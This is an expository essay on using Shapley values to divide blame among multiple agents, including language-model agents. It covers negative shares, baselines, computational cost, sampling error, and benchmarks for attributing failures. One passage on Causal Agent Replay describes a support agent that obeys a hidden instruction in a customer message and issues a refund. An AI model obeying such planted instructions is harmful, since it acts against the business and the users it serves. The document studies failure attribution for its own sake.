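Lando and Schweizer (2021) set negative shares to zero in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, assuming that nobody can have a negative liability. The remaining shares then add up to more than the loss. This does not undermine the incentives they study, which require payments to cover at least the victim's loss. But the company in the purchasing example would receive 80 for a loss of 70, and they note that courts sometimes forbid victims to profit in this way, especially in civil law countries. Setting negative shares to zero therefore suits fines, which need not equal the loss, better than compensation.

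It also violates additivity, as another of their examples shows. Two firms pollute a river. The first firm's chemical alone would kill 70 fish of one species, and the second firm's alone would kill 70 of another. Together the chemicals neutralise each other's effect on those two species but kill 100 fish of a third. If every fish is worth 1, dividing the total loss gives each firm 50. If a court instead divides the loss for each species separately, the first firm gets 35 for the first species and the second firm gets −35, because the second firm's chemical saved those fish. For the second species the shares are reversed, and for the third each firm gets 50. The signed shares still add up to 50 per firm. But if the court sets the negative shares to zero before adding, each firm owes 85, and together they pay 170 for a loss of 100.

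Rescaling restores the right total. In the purchasing example, multiplying A's 50 and B's 30 by 70/80 gives 43.75 and 26.25. This would suit vendors who have to split a bill and can't make C's vendor a payee, but the result depends on which harms they settle together. Suppose C also deleted a file worth 10, unrelated to the payment. If the vendors settle the two losses separately, A's vendor pays 43.75, B's pays 26.25 and C's pays 10. If they settle them together, C's signed share is $-10+10=0$, so no share is negative and no rescaling is needed. A's vendor then pays 50, B's pays 30 and C's pays nothing. A's share rises by 6.25 because of a file A never touched, which violates both strong monotonicity and additivity. When C was only doing its job, the split of 45 and 25 from the best-policy baseline serves the same purpose without violating any axiom.

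Suppose we divide the harm done and the harm prevented as two separate games. If all three agents are players in both, the Shapley value divides the harm of 100 into 60 for A, 40 for B and 0 for C, and the recovery of 30 into 10 each. Subtracting the second division from the first gives the signed shares of 50, 30 and −10 again, as additivity requires. To get a different result, we have to credit the whole recovery to C, which leaves A with 60, B with 40 and C with −30. Averaging the agents' marginal contributions over only the two orders in which C comes last gives the same numbers.

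This division belongs to the *Harsanyi set*, which *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms* (2023) defines as all divisions that share each group's dividend among its members in any proportions. *On Decomposition of Solutions for Coalitional Games* (2019) describes a related set, the selectope, built from divisions that assign each dividend to a single member. Assigning the whole recovery to C violates symmetry, because the three agents are interchangeable in the part $-30\,u_{\{A,B,C\}}$. Justifying it requires a fact from outside the harm function, namely that C acted to limit the loss while A and B caused it. It suits a company that wants to reward monitoring, since C's vendor gets credit for everything C recovered, but the other vendors would have to pay 100 for a loss of 70 to fund the reward.

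One can also alter the marginal contributions before averaging them. *Absolute Shapley Value* (Liu, 2020) compares keeping their signs, setting negative ones to zero and taking absolute values as ways to measure how important data points are for training a model. Liu trained a classifier on the 35 lowest-ranked points of a small data set of flower measurements. Its accuracy was 100 percent when the ranking used signed contributions, about 63 percent when negative ones were set to zero and 60 percent when it used absolute values. The signed ranking had placed influential points at the bottom because their influence was negative. The test was small, and the last two methods gave similar results. Absolute values may help find agents with a large influence in either direction. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) uses them to measure how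 concentrated risk is among agents. They would be absurd as a measure of blame, because they would assign blame of 10 to C for recovering 30.

### Why the sign does not measure merit

A negative share might look like a commendation, but an agent can get one by accident. In an example by Lando and Schweizer, a doctor prescribes a drug that would kill the patient, and a nurse negligently fails to give it. The patient survives but suffers a setback from the lack of treatment. They value the patient's life at 10 and the setback at 1. The doctor's error alone would have cost 10, the nurse's alone would have cost 1, and both together also cost 1. The shares are

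$$\varphi_{\text{doctor}}=\tfrac12(10)+\tfrac12(1-1)=5,\qquad \varphi_{\text{nurse}}=\tfrac12(1)+\tfrac12(1-10)=-4.$$

The nurse was careless and would have harmed a competent doctor's patient. Her share is negative only because her mistake happened to cancel the doctor's worse one. Treating harm done and harm prevented separately would make this worse, lowering her share to −9 by crediting her with the whole life saved. Setting her share to zero would still leave the doctor with 5, five times the actual loss. Lando and Schweizer cap the total in this example, so the doctor pays 1 and the nurse pays nothing. The NESS test gives the opposite result, with the nurse liable for the whole setback, because it doesn't count the life she saved.

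They have found no court case in which two wrongdoers counteracted each other like this. If a wrongful act also benefits the victim, American courts seem to subtract the benefit mainly when it concerns the same interest as the harm. So a court would probably subtract C's recovery, since the company lost money and got some of it back. It is less clear what a court would do if an agent's mistake leaked customer data but also stopped a fraudulent payment.

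An agent can also have a positive share even though it reduced the harm in the actual incident. Suppose C's checks delay payments and cost the company 15 whenever C is running. With both faults, the company now loses 85, compared with 100 without C. But C adds 15 to the harm in the four orders where it comes before at least one of the faults, and lowers it by 15 only in the other two. Its share is therefore 5. This is reasonable as an average over all combinations of faults, because C usually only adds expense, but it misdescribes C's effect in this incident.

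Finally, an agent may have helped create the danger it later reduced. Suppose C had switched off a spending limit that would have kept the loss from both faults at 60. Without the limit, the loss reached 100, and C then recovered 30. If C's baseline removes only the recovery, its share is still −10. If the baseline also leaves the spending limit on, the two faults cost 60 without C and 70 with it, so C bears a third of the extra 10, or 3.33. The second baseline is the right one for comparing the agents, because otherwise a vendor could earn credit by having its agent cause a problem and partly solve it.

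A single share of 3.33 is less useful for training C, because it combines a bad decision with a good one. If we treat the two acts as separate players and assume that C would have recovered 30 with or without the limit, switching off the limit gets 13.33 and the recovery gets −10. Yang and colleagues raise a similar concern about OmegaPRM, a method that labels every step after the first error as invalid. They argue that in a team of agents this would unfairly penalise later attempts to repair the error.

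## The cost of computing the shares

Computing exact Shapley shares requires knowing how much harm every coalition of agents would cause, and each additional agent doubles the number of coalitions. If the agents behave partly at random, the investigator also has to run each coalition several times and average the results. At 30 runs per coalition, ten agents require 30,720 runs and twenty require about 31 million. If each run lasts one minute and runs happen one at a time, the investigation takes about three weeks for ten agents and sixty years for twenty. For the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face, the number of coalitions would have 211 digits.

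Repeating every coalition 30 times is also wasteful. Suppose ten agents cause a harm that is either 0 or 1 in any one run. With 30 runs, the estimate of $v(S)$ has a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of up to 0.09. An agent's share combines all 1,024 estimates, whose errors partly cancel, so its standard error is at most 0.02. If all coalitions are equally unpredictable, 86 percent of the share's variance comes from four of them: the empty coalition, the agent alone, all ten agents, and everyone except the agent. Each of these has a weight of 1/10 in the Shapley formula, and no other coalition has a weight above 1/90. Across all ten agents, there are 22 such high-weight coalitions, and extra runs on these reduce the error most.

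### Harms that are easy or hard to divide exactly

Deng and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, argued that we should judge a rule for fair division partly by how much computation it requires. "There is something obviously unfair about a concept of 'fairness' that requires a supercomputer", they wrote. They studied a network game in which a coalition's value is the total weight of the links between its members, such as the income from highways between cities. Each player's Shapley share is half the weight of its own links, and computing the shares of all $n$ players takes about $n^2$ operations. The purchasing example almost has this form, with a link of 80 between A and B and 20 that belongs to A alone. The method extends to groups of three or more, whose members divide the group's weight equally, and it stays fast as long as the list of groups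 is short.

If a harm came only from single agents and pairs, computing the shares for twenty agents would require evaluating 211 coalitions (the empty one, 20 single agents and 190 pairs) instead of about a million. But an investigator who has no formula for the harm and can only run the agents doesn't know in advance whether any group of three causes extra harm.

Shares are much harder to compute when the harm depends on a threshold. Deng and Papadimitriou proved that computing the Shapley value is #P-complete when each player has a weight and a coalition wins if its members hold more than half the total. This makes it as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Suppose many firms each pour a whole number of units of waste into a pond, and the fish die if the total exceeds a certain limit. A firm that pours one unit changes the outcome only if the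 firms before it have poured exactly the limit, so computing its share involves counting the groups of other firms with exactly that total. Even checking whether its share is zero requires determining whether such a group exists. *Efficient Computation of the Shapley Value for Game-Theoretic Network Centrality* (2014) lists threshold games on flow networks among the other hard cases.

*The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison* (Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra, 2008) showed that even deciding in which of two weighted voting games a player has the higher Shapley value is intractable in general. A firm that wants to know whether a different limit would have raised its share has to make this comparison.

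These results concern the worst case, which requires very large weights. *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (2025) describes an existing algorithm that computes all the shares in about $n^2q$ steps, where $q$ is the threshold. If a hundred web-scraping agents overload a server that fails at 10,000 requests per second, the algorithm takes about 100 million steps, or seconds on an ordinary computer. The investigator needs to know only how many requests each agent sent. Deng and Papadimitriou stress that the difficulty depends on how the game is described, and for most incidents with language-model agents, the only way to find the values of $v$ is to run the agents.

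### Sampling orders at random

The usual way to avoid visiting every coalition is to average over a random sample of orders:

1. Set every agent to its baseline and measure the harm.
2. Draw a random order of the agents.
3. Switch the agents to their actual behaviour one at a time, in that order. After each switch, measure the harm again and record the change as that agent's contribution.
4. Repeat with new random orders, and average each agent's contributions.

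Jansma (2026), in *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling*, traces this method to a 1960 paper by Mann and Shapley. He shows that the estimated shares satisfy efficiency and the null player axiom exactly, however few orders one draws, but satisfy symmetry only on average. Suppose an investigator draws ten orders for the two people whose fires burned down the house, and one person comes first in seven of them. That person gets 70 percent of the harm and the other gets 30 percent, although the fires were interchangeable. An investigator who knows that two agents are interchangeable can correct this by averaging their estimates.

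The number of orders needed follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of independent random numbers. Let $\hat\varphi_i$ be the average of agent $i$'s contributions over $M$ sampled orders, and let $r$ be the width of the range in which those contributions lie. Then

$$P\bigl(|\hat\varphi_i-\varphi_i|\ge\varepsilon\bigr)\le 2e^{-2M\varepsilon^2/r^2}.$$

To keep the probability of an error of $\varepsilon$ or more below $\delta$, we set the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solve for $M$:

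$$M\ge\frac{r^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

If contributions lie between 0 and 1, then $r=1$. For an error of at most 0.05 with 95 percent confidence, $M$ must be at least $200\ln 40\approx 737.8$, or 738 orders. If contributions lie between −1 and 1, then $r=2$ and four times as many orders are needed, or 2,952. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) includes the same factor of four in its bound. Negative contributions don't always require more samples, because only the width of the range matters. The monitoring agent that recovers 30 of the 100 has contributions between −30 and 0, a narrower range than A's.

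For a loss of $100,000, an error of 0.05 is $5,000. Reducing the error to $1,000 takes 25 times as many sampled orders, because the number of orders grows with the inverse square of the error. The number grows much more slowly with the number of agents. Jansma's version of the bound, which covers every agent's share at once, replaces $2/\delta$ with $2n/\delta$. At an error of 0.05, that gives 1,337 orders for twenty agents and 2,120 for a thousand.

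If the agents behave partly at random, we can do one fresh run after each switch instead of running each coalition 30 times, because averaging over orders also averages out the randomness of individual runs. Each order then takes $n+1$ runs. But a single run can make a harmful agent look helpful, so we have to use $r=2$ even in a monotone game.

| Agents | Coalitions | Runs for exact shares, at 30 per coalition | Runs for 2,952 sampled orders |
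| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,024 | 30,720 | 32,472 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 31 million | 61,992 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | about 33 trillion | 121,032 |

Sampling therefore saves no runs with ten agents at this precision, but it makes the computation feasible with twenty or forty. A vendor that wants to check only its own agent's share needs two runs per order, one with the agents that come before its own and one with its own agent added. The total is 5,904 runs, however many agents there are.

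Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case for how much the contributions vary. If $s$ is their standard deviation in the sample, a common approximation puts the 95 percent margin of error at $1.96\,s/\sqrt{M}$. For contributions between 0 and 1, this approximation requires at most 385 orders instead of 738. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) also proposes stratified sampling, which divides the coalitions into groups and samples each one separately so that none is left out by chance.

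Jansma tested sampling on a simple climate model with 14 factors, such as carbon dioxide and volcanic activity, where he could compute all 16,384 combinations. The outcome was how far and for how long warming exceeds 2°C by 2100, so it also involved a threshold. Adding up the effects of each factor alone left 23 percent of the total unexplained, but the sampled shares of carbon dioxide and methane quickly approached their exact values.

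### Reversed orders and orders cut short

Antithetic sampling, a common refinement, uses each sampled order together with its reverse. An agent that joins early in one order joins late in the other, so an unusually high contribution is often paired with an unusually low one. Adding faults in the reverse order also produces the same differences as repairing them in the original order, so each pair gives equal weight to adding and repairing faults.

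*Shapley Values* (2025) shows that one ordering of the agents and its reverse are enough to give the exact shares if no part of the harm involves more than two agents. When a part involves two agents, one completes it in the original order and the other completes it in the reverse, so each gets half. For twenty agents, this requires evaluating only 40 coalitions. The method fails when a part involves three agents. If X, Y and Z are all needed for a loss of 90, Z completes it in the order X, Y, Z and X completes it in the reverse. X and Z then get 45 each and Y gets nothing, but the correct shares are 30 each.

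Jansma's condition for reversing to help is that an agent's contributions in the two orders are negatively correlated. A simple threshold can violate this condition. If a harm occurs as soon as two of three agents are at fault, the agent in second place always completes it and is also second in the reverse order. The reversed order then tells the investigator nothing new, so half of the runs are wasted. For regression problems, *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression* (2023) reports that reversed orders often made the estimates converge more than twice as fast, but helped little when the data were poorly conditioned, which typically happens when some inputs nearly duplicate others.

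An investigator can also save runs by stopping partway through an order and giving the remaining agents 0. In a monotone game this is safe once the harm is close to $v(N)$, because the remaining contributions can't be negative and can't add up to more than the gap. Stopping after several agents in a row have changed nothing is much riskier. If a loss requires the faults of all ten agents, the first nine add nothing and the tenth adds the whole harm, so stopping after five agents with no change would give every agent 0 in every order.

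If the game isn't monotone, an investigator can't safely stop evaluating an order even when the harm reaches $v(N)$, because later agents can still change it. Suppose a monitor could have recovered 30 of the 100 in the purchasing example, but another agent, E, blocked the recovery. In the order A, B, monitor, E, the harm reaches 100 after B, falls to 70 after the monitor and returns to 100 after E. An investigator who stops at 100 skips the last two steps. If the investigator does this in every order, E's share will be 5 instead of 7.5, and the monitor's will be 0 instead of −2.5.

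### Sampling error in a blame allocation

Suppose a sample of 738 orders gives one agent an estimated share of 0.30 and another 0.26. Either estimate could be off by 0.05, so the second agent may have contributed more. To check, the investigator can subtract one agent's contribution from the other's in each order and average the differences. These differences lie between −1 and 1 in a monotone game with a total harm of 1, so establishing a gap of 0.04 with 95 percent confidence could take 4,612 orders. If the two agents contributed equally, their estimates would almost always differ slightly and suggest a ranking, but no number of orders would establish one.

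The seriousness of sampling error depends on how the shares are used. If the vendors split a $100,000 loss by the estimates, one of them may pay a few thousand dollars too much. If the company bans the agent with the largest share, the random choice of orders may determine which vendor loses its contract. When deciding on a ban, the company should treat agents as tied if the difference between their shares is within its margin of error. Publishing the sampled orders would also let a vendor check that nobody repeated the sampling until it gave a convenient ranking.

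Sampling can also miss small shares. An agent that completes a harm in one order out of a thousand has a share of 0.001, or a million dollars of a billion-dollar loss. A sample of 738 orders has a 48 percent chance of including none of the orders in which the agent completes the harm. The agent then appears to be a null player, and because all its sampled contributions are 0, the approximate margin of error is 0 as well. The estimate is still within the promised 0.05, because that limit is an absolute amount and doesn't depend on the size of the share. Guaranteeing that an estimate is right to within a constant factor is intractable in general, even for weighted voting games, according to *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series*.

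Sampling more orderings of the agents also can't settle a dispute over the baseline. Changing the baseline from B checking all of its orders to checking half of them cut B's share from 40 to 20, a change far larger than the sampling error in any of these calculations.

### Degrees of responsibility for road crashes

If we know how the agents interact, we may not need to sample from all of them. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Responsible?*, used such knowledge to divide responsibility for road crashes. They start from a record of the vehicles' movements before the crash. For each moment in the record and each group of vehicles, they calculate the probability of a crash if that group had acted as safely as possible at that moment, the others had done what they actually did, and every vehicle had acted as safely as possible from the next moment on. They add up these probabilities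 over all moments, apply the Shapley value, rescale the results to add up to 1, and call each vehicle's rescaled share its degree of responsibility.

Under the assumption that everyone behaves safely afterwards, the measure assigns no responsibility for a mistake that somebody could still have corrected with certainty, however careless it was. In the purchasing example, let the "crash" be paying for a wrong order. When A places the order, a careful B could still cancel it, so A's mistake doesn't raise the probability of a crash. When B pays, only B can prevent the crash. B's degree of responsibility is therefore 1 and A's is 0. Rescaling the shares to sum to 1 also hides bad luck. For the two vehicles on snow, it would change shares of 0.64 and 0.24 to 0.73 and 0.27, as if the snow had contributed nothing.

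To save computation, Niu and colleagues include as players only the vehicles that could have reduced the risk by changing their own action at some moment while the other vehicles' actions stayed the same. Finding these vehicles takes time proportional to the total number of vehicles, but the search is essentially the but-for test and fails in the same cases. It would exclude both of the agents that published the price list at the same moment, whereas the full calculation would assign each of them half the blame.

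They also propose ignoring distant vehicles. Each vehicle is linked to its neighbours, and if a vehicle's influence shrinks by a constant factor $\gamma<1$ with every additional link, considering only vehicles within $k$ links changes a share by at most a constant times $\gamma^{k+1}$. With $\gamma=0.5$ and a constant of 1, four links would keep the error to about 0.03. The assumption that influence shrinks with distance is plausible for traffic but less so for software agents. A messenger can forward a wrong order without weakening its effect, and agents that share a message board are all direct neighbours.

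The experiments don't show how well these shortcuts work, because the three simulated crashes involved only two or three vehicles each. In the three-vehicle crash, a car made a U-turn and hit a motorcycle, and either could have avoided the collision by stopping. Each received a share of 0.5, and the third vehicle received 0. The calculation took 88.49 seconds, compared with 3.00 and 1.55 seconds for the two-vehicle crashes. Much of the computing time comes from the number of possible situations. With eight positions and up to four actions per vehicle, three vehicles have up to 32,768 combinations at each moment, and a fourth vehicle would multiply that by 32.

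### Attributing an outcome to a million accounts

*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) avoids coalitions altogether by using the Aumann–Shapley value, which Robert Aumann and Shapley developed for games with a continuum of players. Instead of switching agents on one at a time, the method moves all of them gradually from their baselines to their actual behaviour, at the same pace. At every instant, each agent is responsible for the part of the increase that its own movement causes. If $x_i$ is agent $i$'s actual behaviour as a number, $b_i$ its baseline and $H$ the harm, then

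$$\varphi_i=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial H}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b+\tau(x-b)\bigr)\,d\tau,$$

where $\tau$ runs from 0 (everyone at baseline) to 1 (everyone's actual behaviour). For agents described by several numbers, we add up the results. The shares sum to the attributable harm, and one calculation of the slopes at each $\tau$ serves all the agents.

To apply this to the purchasing example, we have to assume degrees of fault $s$ for A and $t$ for B, each between 0 and 1. If the harm is $20s+80st$, A gets $\int_0^1(20+80\tau)\,d\tau=60$ and B gets $\int_0^1 80\tau\,d\tau=40$, the same as their Shapley shares. But the harm could also be $20s+80s^2t$, which has the same four values when each fault is either present or absent. A would then get 73.3 and B 26.7. The division depends on how much harm partial faults would have caused, which may have no meaning for an agent that either pays an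 invoice or doesn't.

The formula also requires the harm to change smoothly. The paper replaces thresholds with smooth approximations and warns that conclusions about these may not carry over to the original measure. In the salmon pond, any smooth function of the total pollution gives shares proportional to the amounts poured, so the firm with 50 of the 110 units bears 45 percent, whereas its Shapley share is two thirds. Many people might prefer the proportional split, but it is a different rule, though the gap usually becomes small when there are very many small polluters.

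The paper applies the method to public data from the social network Bluesky for April 7–20, 2026, covering 1,671,587 active users and five topics. The researchers filtered out bots to limit the data to human users as far as possible. They described each user by follower count, posts on the topic and replies received, all on a logarithmic scale. One of their measures of a topic's success, heat, increases with the product of the averages of these three quantities. Attributing heat to a million users took about 9 milliseconds, compared with about 15 minutes for a Shapley value estimated from 1,000 samples.

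For a topic called Mythos, the 10 percent of users with the most followers accounted for 24 percent of the heat. In panels of 100 users drawn from the most visible 5 percent, as a small study might choose them, the same upper tiers accounted for 48 percent. In random panels of 100, they accounted for only 10.5 percent, so a small sample can overstate or understate their share. An investigator who reconstructs an incident from only its most active agents will probably overstate the share of the prominent ones in a similar way.

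The paper also examines whether multiplying all of a panel's shares by the same factor can correct them. This always works if the outcome is an average of separate contributions from each agent. Otherwise it can fail, as in an example with three agents whose activity levels are 1, 1 and 2, where the outcome is proportional to the sum of the products of all pairs of levels. The full shares are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Analysing only the second and third agents gives each a share of 0.5, so correcting these shares would require multiplying the second agent's by 0.6 and the third's by 0.8. According to the abstract, a common factor exists exactly when the outcome is linear in this sense, but the proof covers only particular nonlinear outcomes, and the general claim remains a conjecture.

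In the Bluesky data, the best common factor left an error of 10 to 30 percent for heat and about 90 percent or more for two measures of how unevenly activity was distributed, but the order of users within a panel barely changed. The theorem doesn't explain most of the difference between 24 and 48 percent. The paper attributes the size of that difference mainly to who was in the panel, and a clear shift appeared even for an outcome that was a simple average.

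The choice of baseline affected the ranking far more. By default, the researchers compared each user with an account that had no followers, posts or replies. Using the average user as the baseline gave nearly the same ranking. Using each user's first-day data gave a ranking whose correlation with the default was only 0.08, although the top ten users mostly stayed the same. The researchers consider this baseline too sensitive to daily fluctuations, but someone assigning blame for an event would naturally want to compare it with the situation before it began.

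The paper describes its shares as "not a claim of counterfactual causation". They can be computed quickly only because the method takes everyone's recorded activity as given, without modelling how other users would have reacted to a change. Under the heat measure, a user's share is the average of their fractions of the panel's total followers, posts and replies on the logarithmic scale. A popular account therefore gets a positive share of the heat even if it never posted about the topic. Finding out whether the discussion would have spread without a particular account would require rerunning it with that account changed and letting the other users respond.

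## Tests on systems of language-model agents

Researchers have computed Shapley shares for language-model agents in simulated markets, planning tasks and failed runs. These tests can check whether estimated shares are close to exact ones, whether changing the agents or actions with the largest shares would have prevented the harm, and whether the shares match people's judgements of responsibility. The evidence is strongest on accuracy, mixed on prevention and very thin on agreement with people.

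### Are the estimates close to the exact shares?

Tang and colleagues ran three simulations, each until an extreme event occurred, meaning that the risk passed a threshold set by experts. In the simulated economy, ten agents decide whether to work or consume, and the risk is how unpredictable inflation has become. In the market, ten agents buy, sell or hold an index, and the risk is how unpredictable its returns are. In the social network, twenty agents like, dislike or ignore posts, and the risk is how far their beliefs diverge.

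Each action is a player. An average run of the economy lasts about 34 steps, so it has about 340 players. To find the value of a coalition, Tang and colleagues rerun the simulation, repeating the recorded actions in the coalition and replacing all the others with safe actions that experts chose. An agent's share of the blame is the sum of the shares of its actions.

Both of these choices affect who gets the blame. Repeating recorded actions prevents the agents from reacting, so a trader that would have sold after the price fell still makes its recorded purchase. Adding up the shares of each agent's actions favours agents that need few actions to do their part. If a loss of 90 requires two acts by X and one by Y, each act gets 30, so X gets 60 and Y gets 30. With agents as the players, each would get 45.

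To check their estimates, Tang and colleagues reduced the economy and the market to four agents and five steps. This left 20 actions and about a million coalitions, few enough to compute the shares exactly. They compared the estimated and exact shares by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. The average similarity over ten runs was between 0.991 and 0.999 for each of five language models with 1,000 samples, but as low as 0.663 with 10 samples.

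These are good results, but a similarity of 0.991 still leaves an overall error of about 13 percent, and it is weak evidence that the small shares are right. The full simulations also used 1,000 samples, but had 14 to 21 times as many players. Shares are smaller on average when there are more players, so an error of a given size matters more in the full simulations than in the check.

*Causal Agent Replay* includes a test small enough to verify by hand. The players are the steps of one agent's run, and the baseline for each step is a fresh draw from the agent's usual behaviour. The test case is a synthetic model with three steps and no language model, in which the outcome is bad only if the first two steps both go wrong. The attributable harm is 0.91, which implies that a redrawn step goes wrong with probability 0.3. The outcome is then certain to be bad if both errors stay in place, has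 a 0.3 chance of being bad if one does, and a 0.09 chance if neither does. The exact share of each error is

$$\tfrac12(0.3-0.09)+\tfrac12(1-0.3)=0.455.$$

The tool estimated 0.44 and 0.45, and about 0 for the harmless third step.

The same tool can also examine one step at a time by redrawing that step and rerunning everything after it. In the two-error case, this method counts some of the harm twice. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, so it lowers the chance of a bad outcome by 0.91. Redrawing only the second lowers it by 0.7. The two effects add up to 1.61, although the total to be explained is only 0.91.

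*Causal Agent Replay* chooses a single culprit by taking the latest step at which a redraw still makes a detectable difference. This works well for a customer-support agent that reads a message containing a hidden instruction, decides to obey it and then issues a refund. The rule picks the decision to obey, whereas a naive reader of the log would blame the refund. But in the two-error case, the rule would blame only the second error even though both contributed equally, so the Shapley estimate is more informative there.

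### Does changing the high-share actions prevent the harm?

An accurate share can still be useless for prevention if it measures the wrong thing. To test this, Tang and colleagues took the three or ten actions with the largest shares, replaced them with safe ones, reran the simulation and measured how far the risk fell. They used five runs for each combination of model and simulation. For comparison, they also selected actions in four other ways: at random, by two methods that ask a language model to score the actions, and by AgenTracer, a method based on counterfactual reruns. The table shows the average fall in risk across the five models from replacing ten actions.

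| Simulation | Random choice | AgenTracer | Shapley shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economy | 4.5% | 14.1% | 36.8% |
| Market | 1.7% | 42.6% | 60.2% |
| Social network | 6.9% | 22.1% | 21.8% |

The two methods that ask a language model did about as well as random choice. Counting the tests with three and with ten actions separately, the Shapley shares gave the largest fall in risk in 24 of 30 comparisons, and AgenTracer did in the other six. In one economy, replacing the three actions with the largest shares raised the risk by 32 percent, although random choice raised it by 86 percent. The published results for three actions in the market are identical for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku under all five methods, which looks like a copying error.

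The test uses the same safe actions and rerun procedure as the calculation of the shares, so it shows that the shares predict effects inside the simulation. It can't show whether the safe actions were a sensible baseline or how the agents would have reacted. It also measures the but-for effect of a whole group of actions, which the Shapley value was not designed to maximise.

Tang and colleagues conclude that "a small subset" of agents is typically responsible for most of the risk, which would make prevention easier, but their results support only the weaker claim that the risk was unevenly spread. Their evidence is the Gini coefficient of the absolute values of the agents' shares, which is 0 when all shares are equal and approaches 1 when one agent has everything. The averages for the five models were 0.46 to 0.61 in the economy, 0.43 to 0.51 in the market and 0.33 to 0.40 in the social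 network. If $k$ of $n$ agents divide the risk equally and the rest have none, the coefficient is $1-k/n$. It would therefore be 0.5 if five of ten agents divided the risk equally, and 0.35 if thirteen of twenty did.

They also report that agents tend to raise or lower the risk together. The measure they use for this averaged 0.25 to 0.35 in the market, but ten equally influential agents that each tossed a coin would score 0.25. The scores in the economy and the social network were clearly above chance.

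The timing results are more useful for prevention. In the economy, actions in the first 21 to 54 percent of the run, depending on the model, accounted for 90 percent of the risk needed to pass the threshold. In the market and the social network, the 90 percent mark usually came close to the event. A company that monitors such an economy for visible trouble might therefore intervene long after the actions that accounted for most of the risk.

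Computing Shapley shares may be unnecessary if the goal is only to find the most important agent. Lu and colleagues compared Shapley shares with leave-one-out attribution, the but-for test applied to a team's performance. Their teams of four to six GPT-5.4 agents planned tasks in Minecraft, handled office workflows, researched questions and wrote code. They ran each configuration three times, computed the agents' values on 100 tasks and tested interventions on 200 others. Leave-one-out identified the key agents as effectively as the methods that evaluate many coalitions, and it cost 2.2 to 11.9 times less.

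This probably depends on the teams having specialised roles. Like the but-for test, leave-one-out gives 0 to every agent whose work another agent duplicates, as Jiang and colleagues point out, so an investigator who suspects that several agents made the same mistake can't rely on it. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* also credits Lu and colleagues with testing the Banzhaf index and running experiments on about 1,000 agents, but it cites their paper under a different subtitle. The comparison in *Agents that Matter* covers leave-one-out and the Shapley, Owen and Myerson values, on much smaller teams.

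Lu and colleagues also tested a shortcut in which a language model predicts how the team would have performed without an agent. On the Minecraft tasks, these predictions disagreed with real reruns in 30 to 52 percent of cases, mostly because the model predicted success where the team failed. GPT-5.4 predicted no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini. The same bias would distort blame for a failure, because a judge who wrongly believes that the task would have succeeded without an agent will blame that agent too much.

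Whether a change counts as prevention depends on the outcome measured. Lu and colleagues audited a medical team of agents and found that agents that improved diagnostic accuracy could worsen the team's ethics scores. Intervening on the counterproductive roles improved the ethics scores without making the diagnoses less accurate. This is good evidence that attribution can guide repairs, although a single overall score would have hidden the problem.

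Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) combined Shapley values with causal inference in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, and tested whether the resulting diagnoses help repair failures. They treat the agents as the players, but the main text doesn't specify a baseline for the Shapley calculation. To find the agent most responsible, they multiply each agent's Shapley value by the improvement they would expect if that agent had performed normally. This score is zero if the improvement would not have been enough for success.

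The products no longer add up to the total harm. In the purchasing example, A's score is $60\times100=6{,}000$ and B's is $40\times80=3{,}200$, or 65 and 35 percent after rescaling. If a cancelled order that costs 20 doesn't count as a success, B's score drops to zero. When two agents independently publish the same price list, both scores are zero, as under the but-for test.

For the repair test, Ma and colleagues took 50 failed runs from Who&When, a benchmark in which human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive error. GPT-4o used the diagnosis to correct the faulty step, and the agents continued from there. The success rate was 37.8 percent, compared with 15.4 percent without a correction and 18.3 percent with a random one. Targeted repairs helped, but the test didn't include repairs based on a simpler diagnosis, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the Shapley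 value.

Yang and colleagues propose turning shares into training signals, but this has not yet been tested. They would use the Shapley value only for successful runs, arguing that a failed run scores 0 and leaves nothing to divide. This is true only if the baseline team also scores 0. If competent replacements would have scored 1, there is a shortfall of 1 to divide among the agents. Using a harm function means measuring failures this way. For failed runs, Yang and colleagues would search for the first harmful message and train the model to prefer a better one, while giving credit to later attempts at repair. In the purchasing example, the first harmful message is A's order, so training might not treat B's failure to check it as an error.

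### Do the shares match human judgements?

In the main benchmarks for failure attribution, the task is to identify one responsible agent and one decisive step. Who&When uses a but-for test, in which an error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, with everything before it unchanged and everything after it adjusting to the correction. If several errors qualify, the earliest counts as decisive (definition restated by Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026, in *BLADE*).

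*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step differently for its benchmark, TraceElephant, as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent has the job of verifying it, the run is still recoverable, so a verifier that misses the error is blamed for the failure. This rule applies only if checking is explicitly part of the later agent's role. It therefore depends, as a baseline does, on what one may expect of each agent.

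The definitions can pick different agents. In the purchasing example, suppose success means not paying for a wrong order, and checking orders is B's job. Either a correct order from A or a proper check by B would have led to success, so Who&When picks A, whose error came first. TraceElephant picks B, because B could still have stopped the payment. For the case where either fault suffices, suppose A publishes the price list just before B does.

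| Rule | Purchasing example | Either fault suffices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who&When | A | Nobody |
| TraceElephant | B | A |
| Shapley shares | A 60, B 40 | A 50, B 50 |

In the last column, correcting one publication would not have prevented the other, so there is no decisive error under Who&When's definition. Under TraceElephant's, the loss became inevitable when A published.

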